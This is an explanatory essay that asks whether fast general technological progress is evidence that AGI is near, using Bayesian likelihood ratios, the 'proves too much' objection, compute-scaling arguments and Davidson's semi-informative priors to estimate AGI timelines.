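# Does General Technological Progress Show That AGI Is Near?

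## What the argument says and what "closer to AGI" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across almost all intellectual work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, best given as probabilities over years. One popular argument for a short timeline is that technology as a whole is advancing fast, so AGI must be near. Supporters point to faster chips, better medicines and materials, and pocket devices that were science fiction a generation ago.

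Critics usually accept all of that but reply that the same progress also brings us closer to fusion power, a cure for ageing, and whatever else people will one day build. If fast general progress is a reason to expect AGI soon, it is a reason to expect all of these soon, and few people who make the argument about AGI would make it about ageing. This reply is only about whether general progress is evidence that AGI is near, and it leaves open whether AGI is near. Someone who expects AGI in two years because of what AI systems can already do can accept it.

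### Where the argument and the reply come from

The argument is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" for technology on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought itself, and in 1909 predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, was surer that a technological "singularity" would come (roughly, a point past which change is too fast for people to follow) than of how it would come about, which he thought "not important". By 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was writing of "Moore's Law for everything", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

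The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its most ambitious form in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). According to the line under the headline, the accelerating pace of progress "means that our intelligent creations will soon eclipse us". The article itself is more careful. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" holds that each advance speeds up the next, in biological evolution as in engineering, and the best evidence for it comes from computing. Across 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century, speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every year by the time Kurzweil was writing. But Kurzweil concedes that processing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and that the software matters more. Kurzweil proposes getting the software by copying the human brain with ever better scanners. So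 even this version of the argument relies on a claim about intelligence in particular, in addition to the general law. Kurzweil also uses the law to forecast microscopic robots in the bloodstream and the merger of people with their machines.

That breadth bothered the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who observed in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that following exponential growth to its logical conclusion leads to superintelligence, healing nanorobots and direct communication between minds alike. His observation is close to the reply that "we are closer to everything". That wording seems to have no single author, and people mostly encounter it in conversation and on forums such as LessWrong, where readers debate AGI timelines.

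The "closer to everything" reply is easy to confuse with other objections. Some critics deny that technology is accelerating. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, holds that growth under competition flattens into an S-curve, and Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. People who make the "closer to everything" reply don't need these claims, because they accept that progress is fast and deny that this shows AGI is near. The physicist David Deutsch goes much further. The summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* includes the point that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". If Deutsch is right, even a vastly better chatbot is no step towards AGI, a question that the reply about fusion and ageing doesn't address.

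The evidence used in the everyday argument has also changed. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), each new language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) comes with a table of benchmark scores, and people frequently read the rising scores as a sign that general intelligence is approaching. Whether or not that argument is good, it starts from AI, so pointing to fusion power doesn't rebut it. People discussing timelines constantly switch between this argument and the one from general technological progress, often within a sentence.

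### Fewer days, fewer missing parts, better odds

Suppose you order a sofa and the shop gives you no delivery date. On Tuesday the sofa is one day closer to arriving than it was on Monday, whether it comes on Wednesday or next year. Knowing that it is closer than before therefore doesn't tell you whether it is close, which depends on how much time remains.

AGI works the same way if "closer" means fewer days until the event. If AGI will ever exist, it gets one day closer every day, just as it did in the Middle Ages. That is why Deutsch and Siskin can consistently say that AGI is inevitable and that there is no sign it is imminent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* defends the view that AGI is impossible, and on that view it is not getting closer in this sense.

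Now suppose the shop calls to say that your sofa's frame is finished and only the fabric is missing. The sofa is "closer" in the sense that fewer parts are missing, but you still don't know when it will be ready, because the fabric might be in the back room or on order from a mill that has closed. AGI forecasters face the same problem with continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. One commenter in a 2026 LessWrong discussion called it a major gap in current models and could not predict whether a great fix would take six months or six years. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) holds that AGI needs discoveries that nobody has made and perhaps nobody ever will, but also that only a small step may remain once those insights have occurred. If so, the count of finished parts could stay low until just before AGI is achieved.

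Most people want to know how likely AGI is to arrive within a given period, such as ten years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi frames the dispute this way and argues that AGI is not extremely likely to come in under ten years. The period matters in practice, Tsvi thinks, because people working to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) put too much of their effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within that time.

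*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) turns a list of missing parts into a probability. It lists the steps that must all succeed by the date, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, while ten at 97% give about 74%, so a high result requires near-certainty about most of the steps. Each figure has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Steps in technology tend to succeed together, so treating them as independent gives an answer that is too low.

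The two measures can even move in opposite directions, because whether a step forward raises the probability depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose the shop promised the frame in a week and took two months. Fewer parts are now missing, but you expect the sofa later than you did when you ordered it. Likewise, if a field solves a real problem on the way to AGI three years later than everyone expected, forecasters may have good reason to push their dates back.

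Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* also separates speed from distance, in this case for AI itself. It argues that AI can be advancing rapidly and still be a long way from AGI if enough progress remains to be made. That reasoning still holds, but the essay dates from a time when models miscounted the letters in "strawberry", so its conclusion that AGI was not near needs checking against what models have done since.

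Much of the appeal of the argument from general progress comes from an unacknowledged shift between these meanings. Nobody can deny that AGI is closer if "closer" means that fewer days remain until it arrives. But people conclude that they should expect AGI soon, which is a claim about probability.

### Closer to which AGI

How much remains also depends on how AGI is defined. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They judge current models already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI by their definition will be superhuman at many things from the start. Fisher and Severini use the term more loosely, for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and say that they have no overly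 precise definition in mind.

Some people think AGI has already arrived under weaker definitions. In February 2026 a LessWrong writer, Gordon, posted *AGI is Here*, which defines AGI as a system that can reason about new things, make plans, achieve goals, and meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can. Gordon thought the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI clearly met all but the last condition, and blamed their inability to make a peanut butter sandwich more on the equipment around them than on the models. Gordon called them "minimum viable AGI", but granted that what people usually mean by AGI, a more capable system with continual learning and a robot body, had not arrived.

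The comments under the post show how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. One reader wanted AGI to mean a program that can do any task a person can do on a computer, so that a single exception makes a system narrow. By that standard, a system with one lasting weakness would never count as AGI, however good it is at other tasks, though it might under DeepMind's standard of "most" tasks. Another reader compared the question to "which way is my house?", which is useful to ask from across the city but makes no sense in the front yard.

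A forecast that does not say which definition of AGI it uses is therefore nearly impossible to check, and two people can agree on every fact about the machines yet disagree by ten years about when AGI will arrive. This ambiguity is less of a problem for the reply to the argument from general progress, because faster chips and better medicines do not point specifically to AGI under any of these definitions.

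### Prior, likelihood ratio, reference class

Probability theory has a simple rule for how much a piece of evidence should move anyone. It starts from a prior, the probability you give a claim before counting the new evidence. A common way to get one is from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. If one in five of the shop's sofas has arrived within a week of the order, the prior for yours is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Then:

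new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the shop texts you that your sofa has left the warehouse. By now, 90% of customers whose sofas come within the week have received this text, against 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 9, so odds of 1 to 4 that the sofa comes this week rise to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. But the sofa is certain to be a day closer than yesterday whether it comes this week or next spring, so that fact has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If anything, another day without a delivery counts slightly against this week. News that the furniture trade is having a good year might have a ratio slightly above 1. According to the reply, general progress is similarly weak evidence that AGI is near.

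For AGI, choosing a prior is often the hard part, because there are no earlier arrivals to count and the forecaster has to decide what AGI resembles. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* compares it to general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy. These have always started out poor and expensive, and it took years to improve them and form supply chains. The paper gives the lack of any precedent for a sudden leap as its main reason to doubt that early AI will speed everything up enough to bring AGI much sooner. A forecaster who compared AGI to software products would start from a very different prior.

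*AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, another LessWrong post, compares AGI with a single technology. It describes two unnamed technologies, lists points that are all true of one and all false of the other, and asks which the reader would expect first. It concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably further away. In the discussion, one argument for AGI coming first is that a fusion reactor has to hold a delicate balance, whereas AGI, once achieved, would sustain itself, more like a bomb than a reactor. An argument for fusion coming first is that it has occurred in nature for 13.8 billion years, while nobody has ever observed AGI there. All of these points are specific to fusion or AGI. The overall pace of technology is the same for both, so it cannot settle which comes first unless it helps one more than the other.

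## The case that general progress says almost nothing about AGI

Let "AGI is near" mean that AGI arrives within ten years, and "AGI is far" mean that it arrives later or never. In its strongest form, the "closer to everything" objection starts from the rule that an observation supports "near" only if it is more likely when AGI is near than when AGI is far. We should expect technology as a whole to advance in either case, so its advance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds.

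The first step is a theorem of probability: evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this the "weak likelihood principle". It explains why the text from the sofa shop was news and the sofa being a day closer was not. According to the objection, general progress is much like the sofa being a day closer.

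The second step is a claim about the world, and history supports it. Nordmann's grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann uses her life to argue that she saw more progress than he has, but it also shows how much general progress there can be while AGI is many decades away.

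### The calculation

Start with a 20% chance that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose general progress continues with probability 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.90 if it is far. The small gap is there because in a few of the "far" futures a war or a depression has stopped technology altogether, and AGI with it. Then:

likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

new odds = 0.25 × 1.06 ≈ 0.264, a probability of about 21%

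Suppose AGI is near in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds. General progress continues in 190 of those 200 and in 720 of the other 800. If you see progress, you are in one of 910 worlds, and AGI is near in 190 of them. Seeing progress therefore raises the probability that AGI is near from 20% to about 21%.

Now suppose we see a result that bears on AGI specifically, such as an AI system learning an unfamiliar office job in a week from the same instructions a new employee would get. If this result has probability 0.60 when AGI is near and 0.15 when it is far, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds that AGI is near rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. In the 1,000 worlds, the result occurs in 120 where AGI is near and 120 where it is far.

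These numbers are invented, and anyone who thinks that AGI and general progress go together more tightly can raise the 0.95. It won't help much, because another form of Bayes' theorem puts a ceiling on the effect:

new probability = old probability × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence overall)

In the example, general progress had an overall probability of 91%. Even if progress were certain with AGI near, seeing it could raise the probability that AGI is near only from 20% to 0.20 ÷ 0.91, or about 22%. If you were already confident that technology would keep advancing, seeing it advance can't raise that probability much.

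Adding more examples of general progress doesn't fix the argument either. Matching the single AGI-specific result would take 26 independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.06. Faster chips, better medicines and new materials in the same decade are correlated, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

### An inference that works for every technology

Critics also make a version of the objection that doesn't rely on probabilities. They argue that the inference from general progress to AGI proves too much, because if it were sound, it would also establish things we know to be false. Scott Alexander's blog post *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) illustrates this fault with the claim that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

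If "technology is advancing fast, so AGI is near" were a good inference, then "technology is advancing fast, so a cure for ageing is near" would be just as good, and likewise for anything else that people have imagined building. The premise mentions neither AGI nor ageing, so it cannot favour one over the other. Most of these things are not near, so the inference is bad. Gaunilo used the same form of argument in the eleventh century against Anselm, who had argued that God must exist because God is the greatest being anyone can conceive. As Speaks (2005) explains in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, Gaunilo argued that if Anselm's proof were sound, we could give an equally sound proof that the greatest conceivable island exists. We can't, so Anselm's proof is not sound.

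The weak spot is the claim that most of these things are not near. Kurzweil would say many of them are near, including robots in the bloodstream. A reader of the Slate Star Codex post pointed out that an argument proves too much only if it implies something your opponent rejects, and Kurzweil may not reject a near-term cure for ageing. It works better to apply the same reasoning to AGI at an earlier date. Technology was advancing fast in 1910 and again in 1930, and nobody thinks AGI was ten years away in either year. Kurzweil can still reply that progress was slower then and has only now become fast enough. But he would then have to explain why the present pace is enough for AGI in particular, using facts about intelligence and computing.

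Defenders of the inference can also reply that the comparison is unfair because AGI differs from a cure for ageing in a relevant way. AGI may, for example, depend more on computing power or on other inputs that many technologies share. That may well be right, but it replaces the original argument with a better one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Proving Too Much* noted that the original statement may still be true in such cases, but advised, "go get yourself a narrower argument".

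This form of the objection doesn't apply to a modest version of the argument from progress. Another reader of Alexander's post imagined a father who warns his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. That refutes the claim that all criminals are bad influences, but if criminals are bad influences more often than other people, the boyfriend's record is still some evidence. Similarly, someone can say without absurdity that general progress makes AGI, fusion and everything else a bit more likely to come soon. The reply to this claim is that, by the calculation above, the increase for AGI is one percentage point.

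If an argument proves too much, it has a flaw somewhere, but we don't yet know where. The likelihood ratio locates the flaw, which is that the premise is about equally probable whether the conclusion is true or false.

Neither form is a reason to think that AGI is far. A passage from the book *Good and Real*, quoted in the discussion under Alexander's post, distinguishes two ways to rebut an argument. You can invalidate it by finding a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, or you can counter it by giving another argument for the opposite conclusion. The "closer to everything" objection only invalidates. Gaunilo, a monk, attacked Anselm's proof of God's existence but still believed in God. Someone who puts an 80% chance on AGI within ten years, because of what AI systems can do, can likewise accept the objection completely. They would stay at 80% instead of letting general progress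 raise their estimate to about 81%. Concluding that AGI is far because one argument for its being near is bad is what logicians call the argument from fallacy, which is itself a fallacy.

Anyone who thinks AGI is far off needs observations that are more likely if it is far off than if it is near. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to supply some. The discussion there is entirely about AI, not fusion or ageing. People argue over whether AI is improving on an exponential trend faster than Moore's law, and whether the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Newer systems have made some of this out of date, but it is at least evidence that could distinguish a near AGI from a far one.

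### When general progress surprises people

Continued general progress is slight evidence that AGI is near, and a stall would be serious evidence against it. In the example, the probability that general progress stalls was 0.05 with AGI near and 0.10 with AGI far. A stall would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lower the probability that AGI is near from 20% to about 11%, while continued progress raises it only to about 21%. These changes balance because continued progress is much more likely than a stall. With a 91% chance of ending near 21% and a 9% chance of ending near 11%, the expected probability is still 20%, as it must be.

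Progress much faster than expected could matter too. Suppose forecasters thought a great surge in technology across the board had a 10% chance of happening if AGI was far and a 20% chance if it was near. A surge would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a 20% probability that AGI is near to 33%. Whether the two chances should differ that much depends on how strongly advances elsewhere feed into AI, and anyone defending the argument from general progress has to show that the link is strong enough.

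How much someone should learn from continued progress also depends on how strongly they expected it. On an account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any claim that one thing is evidence for another implicitly refers to somebody's prior beliefs. If a person gave continued progress only a 50% chance, perhaps because they expected a long stagnation, seeing it continue could at most double their probability that AGI is near. If they gave it a 91% chance, seeing it continue could multiply that probability by at most 1.1.

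It is hard to say whether technology has beaten expectations. Nordmann, writing in 2008, thought he had seen less progress than his parents had, and much less than his grandparents. A reader who at first had the same impression changed his mind after listing dozens of things that had changed since about 1957, from heart pacemakers and container shipping to satellite navigation. If two people can disagree about how fast progress was over the same fifty years, a claim that the last five were faster than expected deserves little weight. It is easier to judge whether AI results have beaten expectations, because people often write down in advance what they think a system will be able to do.

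### When the progress is in AI

People misuse the objection that "we are always getting closer to everything" when they count progress in AI as general progress. It would be a mistake, for example, to dismiss the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis this way. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove this 1859 conjecture, which bears on how the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

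The objection applies only to evidence that we should have expected whether AGI was near or far. Few people expected this proof. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating never thought he would see even a weaker relative of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. An AI system proved that weaker result in October, and Keating called the proof of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Evidence this surprising could greatly change someone's estimate of whether AGI is near, though it need not.

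Surprise alone doesn't make the proof evidence that AGI is near, because a sudden cure for Alzheimer's disease would also be surprising. The proof also has to be more likely if AGI is near than if it is far, and people disagree about whether it is. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes two readings. The first is that the result is a sign that AI is terrifyingly close to superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says people had named this problem in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. The second is that the kind of intelligence that proves theorems may not extend far beyond maths and coding, so we could end up with systems that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

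Someone who holds the first reading might give the proof a probability of 0.60 if AGI is near and 0.15 if it is far, as in the earlier example, and so raise their estimate that AGI is near from 20% to 50%. Someone who holds the second might think the proof nearly as likely if AGI is far, say 0.50, and so go from 20% to only 23%. The "closer to everything" objection would have left the second reader with almost the same estimate, but theirs depends on a claim about how mathematical skill transfers to other work, which new evidence could overturn. If the same systems started planning weddings well, that reader would have to raise their estimate.

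A quick test of whether the objection applies is to ask whether the observation would be equally good news for an unrelated technology. It applies to higher productivity and better materials, which would be about as encouraging for a cure for ageing as for AGI. An AI system's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be much better news for AGI than for a cure for ageing, except to the extent that AI might go on to cure ageing.

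The test depends on describing the observation fully. AI helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics between September and late November 2026. "Mathematicians had a very good autumn" makes this sound like general progress, but once you know AI's role, you have to estimate the likelihood ratio for the full description. As AI does more of the work in science and engineering, more of what looks like general progress will turn out to be evidence about AI. A critic who treats all of it as general technological progress ignores that evidence.

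### A sceptic who proved too much

The objection that an argument proves too much can also apply to people who expect AGI late. In 2022 a writer on LessWrong argued that there was less than a 10% chance of AGI within 50 years and more than a 25% chance that it would take over 500. The writer used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires that for every job a human can do, there is a program that does it for $25 an hour or less.

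Much of the case was about GPT-3, a two-year-old language model that newer models had overtaken. It produced answers without regard to whether they were right, had no memory beyond its current prompt, and could not spend extra computation on harder questions. People had ideas for fixing these faults, but the sceptic thought the ideas were worth little until someone wrote the code, and that before then nobody could know how many years it would take. The sceptic compared solving intelligence to proving the Riemann Hypothesis, because nobody could tell how much work either would need, whereas building the internet had been an engineering problem.

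One reader predicted that the passage about GPT-3 would age very poorly and suggested coming back to it in 2025. The same reader objected that the argument "seems to prove too much", because it could be made about almost any technology that didn't exist yet, such as self-driving cars, more efficient solar panels or five-minute AI videos. The reader thought it would be silly to expect each of those to take a century.

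The objection was a good one, because "nobody has written the code yet" is true of every program until somebody writes it, just as "technology is advancing" is true whether AGI is near or far. Both have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Also, if nobody can know how long something will take, the honest forecast is a wide range that includes the near future. The sceptic replied that this uncertainty also counts against a forecast centred on the near future, since anyone who makes one is just as confident that AGI won't come late.

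The sceptic answered the main objection better, replying that those other technologies had working precursors. Image generators and self-driving cars already gave decent results, there were obvious ways to improve them, and the techniques for images would probably carry over to video. AGI, the sceptic said, had no comparable precursor and was "not remotely well-captured by any existing computer program". The sceptic asked where the toddler-level, cat-level or even bee-level proto-AGI was.

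This reasoning answers the objection. The sceptic replaced an argument that applied to everything with a fact about AGI, its lack of precursors, that did not hold for the other technologies on the list. Such a lack is more likely if AGI is far than if it is near.

By late 2026 that fact no longer holds. In the same discussion, the sceptic called GPT-3's use of tools "unimaginably far behind humans", because it couldn't run some code, get an error, look the error up and adjust the code. AI coding agents now do this routinely. The sceptic also picked a problem as an example of one whose difficulty we can't know, and a mathematician working with an AI solved it four years later. That doesn't show that AGI will come as quickly, but it does show that a problem can be solved within four years of someone saying "we have no idea how long this will take".

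The claim that no existing program captures any significant part of general intelligence is no longer plausible. Someone could still defend a version of the sceptic's answer by arguing that current systems have nothing like a toddler's ability to learn continually and cope with a messy physical world, though that is debatable. But by the sceptic's own standard, a technology with decent results and obvious next steps should not be forecast to take centuries. AI now has decent results, and people disagree about whether the remaining steps are obvious.

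## The case that general progress still counts

In the earlier example, general progress raised the chance of AGI within ten years by only one percentage point, because such progress was about as likely if AGI was far off as if it was near. The increase would be larger if progress in other fields did a lot to bring AGI about. Some people think it does, arguing that all technology accelerates together or that AI draws on resources that are growing fast. Others use the history of technology to set a starting probability for AGI before they look at any AI system.

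### If everything speeds up

Suppose better instruments and more money made every field of research run 10% faster. A goal 50 years away at the old pace would now take 50 ÷ 1.1, or about 45 years, and a goal 5 years away would take about 4.5. Every goal would arrive sooner, including AGI, but no one could tell from the speed-up whether AGI had been 50 years away or 5.

General technological progress raises the chance that AGI comes within ten years, though not by much. Ten years of faster research achieve as much as eleven years at the old pace, so the speed-up matters only if AGI would otherwise have come in the eleventh year. Someone who gave that a 2% chance should raise their estimate of AGI within ten years by two percentage points.

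Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns makes a much stronger claim, because on that view the pace itself keeps rising. A forecaster who assumes today's pace will therefore put distant technologies much too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pace of all research doubles every ten years. Then the work done after T years, measured in years of work at today's pace, is:

work done = 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1)

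If progress accelerates as Kurzweil expects, a goal that needs 10 years of work at today's pace arrives in just under 8 years. One that needs 100 arrives in 30, and one that needs 1,000 arrives in about 61. This gives Kurzweil a good answer to people who say we have no idea how far off AGI is, and the answer doesn't depend on anything specific to AGI. Someone who can't tell whether AGI needs ten years of work or a thousand can still expect it within about 60 years.

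The problem with this argument is its assumption that everything doubles. Kurzweil's evidence is strongest for computing, but exponential growth there doesn't mean that all fields grow exponentially. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a sceptical blog post, gives the top speed of cars as an example of steady improvement, and measured rates of improvement differ a good deal between fields. The economy as a whole has also grown much more slowly than computing, at a few per cent a year for more than 200 years according to Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). If the pace of research doubles only every 30 years, or grows a little over 2% a year, the goal that is 100 years away at today's pace takes about 52 years, and the one that is 1,000 years away takes about 138.

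Kurzweil's defenders can reply that two centuries is too short to judge by. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. One model that extends the long-run trend projects growth of over 30% a year by some time between 2043 and 2065. But the projection treats 200 years of steady growth as a temporary interruption of that trend, and Karnofsky warns against relying on it too heavily. Even if it is right, it concerns the middle of the century, so it gives little reason to expect AGI within ten years.

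### Inputs that AGI shares with other technologies

Many technologies share inputs such as computing power, researchers and money. Chip makers spent decades making computing cheaper for accountants, scientists and gamers, and AI developers benefited too. Fusion researchers also benefit, because they run simulations, but computing power matters much more to AI. Cheaper chips are therefore better evidence that AGI is near than new medicines are.

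Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI and its economic effects, argues that the chance of AGI is unusually high at present because developers are increasing computing power so quickly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who took part in the dispute about short timelines described earlier, quotes the argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. According to Shulman, the computing power used for machine learning has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the history of AI. Nobody knows how much AGI needs, but developers are moving through the possible amounts much faster than before, so they are much more likely to reach the right amount in any given year.

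Suppose the computing power needed for AGI lies somewhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with each equally likely. Developers who get through one order of magnitude in ten years have a 5% chance of reaching AGI in that time, and developers who get through four have a 20% chance. But spending can't grow fast enough to sustain the faster pace forever. Once companies can no longer afford a computer ten times larger, the yearly chance falls again, so this argument supports either AGI fairly soon or a long wait.

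Benson-Tilsen replies that the argument is valid only if developers are scaling up all the inputs that AGI needs. In Benson-Tilsen's view, one of those inputs, original thinking about what intelligence is, has grown much less than computing power. Many new AI researchers think alike, and many work on scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas. Adding researchers also can't do much to speed up a chain of insights in which each depends on the one before.

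Slow progress on one input can cancel most of the benefit of faster progress on another. Suppose AGI needs both computing power and new ideas, and that at the old pace there would be enough computing power in 32 years and the ideas would arrive in 25. AGI would then come in 32 years. If computing power grows four times as fast, there will be enough of it in 8 years, but AGI will still have to wait 25 years for the ideas. The faster growth brings AGI only seven years closer, and speeding it up further would bring it no closer.

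This assumes that computing power can't replace ideas. Shulman thinks it eventually could, because with enough computing power people could simulate evolution on a scale large enough to produce AGI, much as natural evolution produced humans. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but doubts it would happen soon. Someone who set up such a simulation would probably see almost nothing happen at first, and getting it to work would take new ideas and a lot of engineering. Evolution also needs many successive generations, and adding computers doesn't reduce that number.

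The disagreement is therefore about whether computing power is the scarce input. Benson-Tilsen's claim that ideas are missing is harder to assess now than when the post appeared, because AI has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. If AI systems can also supply original ideas about intelligence, more computing power would produce more ideas, which would strengthen Shulman's argument.

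### A starting probability from history

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) considers someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field. Once a year they learn how many people work on AI, how much computing power those people use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. The report asks how likely this person should think AGI is. Tom Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. The report defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

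Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which might have produced AGI. In the simplest version, a trial is a calendar year. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, so each failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for this kind of problem. He asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. If you start by treating every possible chance of success as equally likely, as Laplace did, then after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n+2). In 2020, after 64 years without success, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

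Davidson thinks this is too high, because before the first trial the rule gives a chance of 1 in 2. The scientists at Dartmouth would have had to expect AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Davidson therefore replaces the 1 in 2 with a lower first-trial probability, 1/k. After n failures:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(k + n)

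Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2, and Davidson's central choice is 300. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years, which gives a chance of 1 in 370 for the next year. For ten years, multiply the chances of failure:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379 ≈ 97.4%

So the chance of AGI within ten years is about 2.6%. With Laplace's k of 2 it would be about 12%.

Seventy years of failure lower the estimate only slightly. With k at 300, the chance of AGI over ten years is 2.6%, and it would be 3.2% if there had been no failures. If you never expected quick success, you learn little from not getting it. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a very low chance, though people sometimes cite the decades of effort as a reason AGI can't be near. An estimate well below 5% has to come mostly from having expected, before research began, that AGI would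 probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on k. Counting calendar years, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 8.9% if k is 100, 4.2% if k is 300 and 1.5% if k is 1,000. Davidson uses four reference classes to look for a reasonable value of k, and admits that the arguments from all four are fairly weak.

Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The report lists 11 examples, all successful, with a median completion time of 75 years. Adjusting for failed projects, Davidson arrives at a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a k of about 300. Developments that transformed work and society are much rarer. If there have been two in history, and they become more likely when technology advances faster, k should be above 130.

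The best data come from mathematics. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson gives this reference class the least weight because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. The data also come from a time when people did mathematics without much help from AI, and a historical rate can be badly wrong when the way people do the work changes.

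Davidson uses the last reference class, technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, to check that the method doesn't give implausibly high probabilities to other technologies. *Thoughts on short timelines* raised this problem in 2018, when some people justified a 10% chance of AGI within ten years by saying that we are too ignorant to go lower. The same reasoning gives 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system. With twenty such independent events, there would be an 88% chance of at least one within ten years, but historically such events have been rarer than that. Davidson supposes that scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive in ten years. This suggests that k should be above 100.

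### Counting trials in computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure, since far more people work on AI now than in 1970. Davidson also tries two other measures, a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far and a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Percentages make sense because nobody knows even roughly how much research or computing power AGI requires. Doubling either one from 100 to 200 units could matter as much as doubling it from a million to two million.

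These are the estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimate rises because the inputs to AI have been growing unusually fast, so each year contains more trials. Shulman's figure gives a simple example. Suppose one trial is the average yearly growth in computing power until 2012, and growth has been four times as fast since then. The 70 years since 1956 then contain 56 + 4 × 14 = 112 failed trials. If the fast growth continues, the next ten years will contain 40 more. With k still at 300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 40 ÷ 451, or about 9%, compared with 2.6% when we count calendar years.

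Davidson's central figure for computing power is higher still, partly because Davidson gives half the weight to a much later starting date. That date reflects the view that serious attempts began only once developers used enough computing power to run something like a human brain. On that view, the earlier decades don't count as failures, so they don't lower the estimate.

To reach an overall figure, Davidson gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). These figures date from 2020. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 2036 figure falls to 4.6%.

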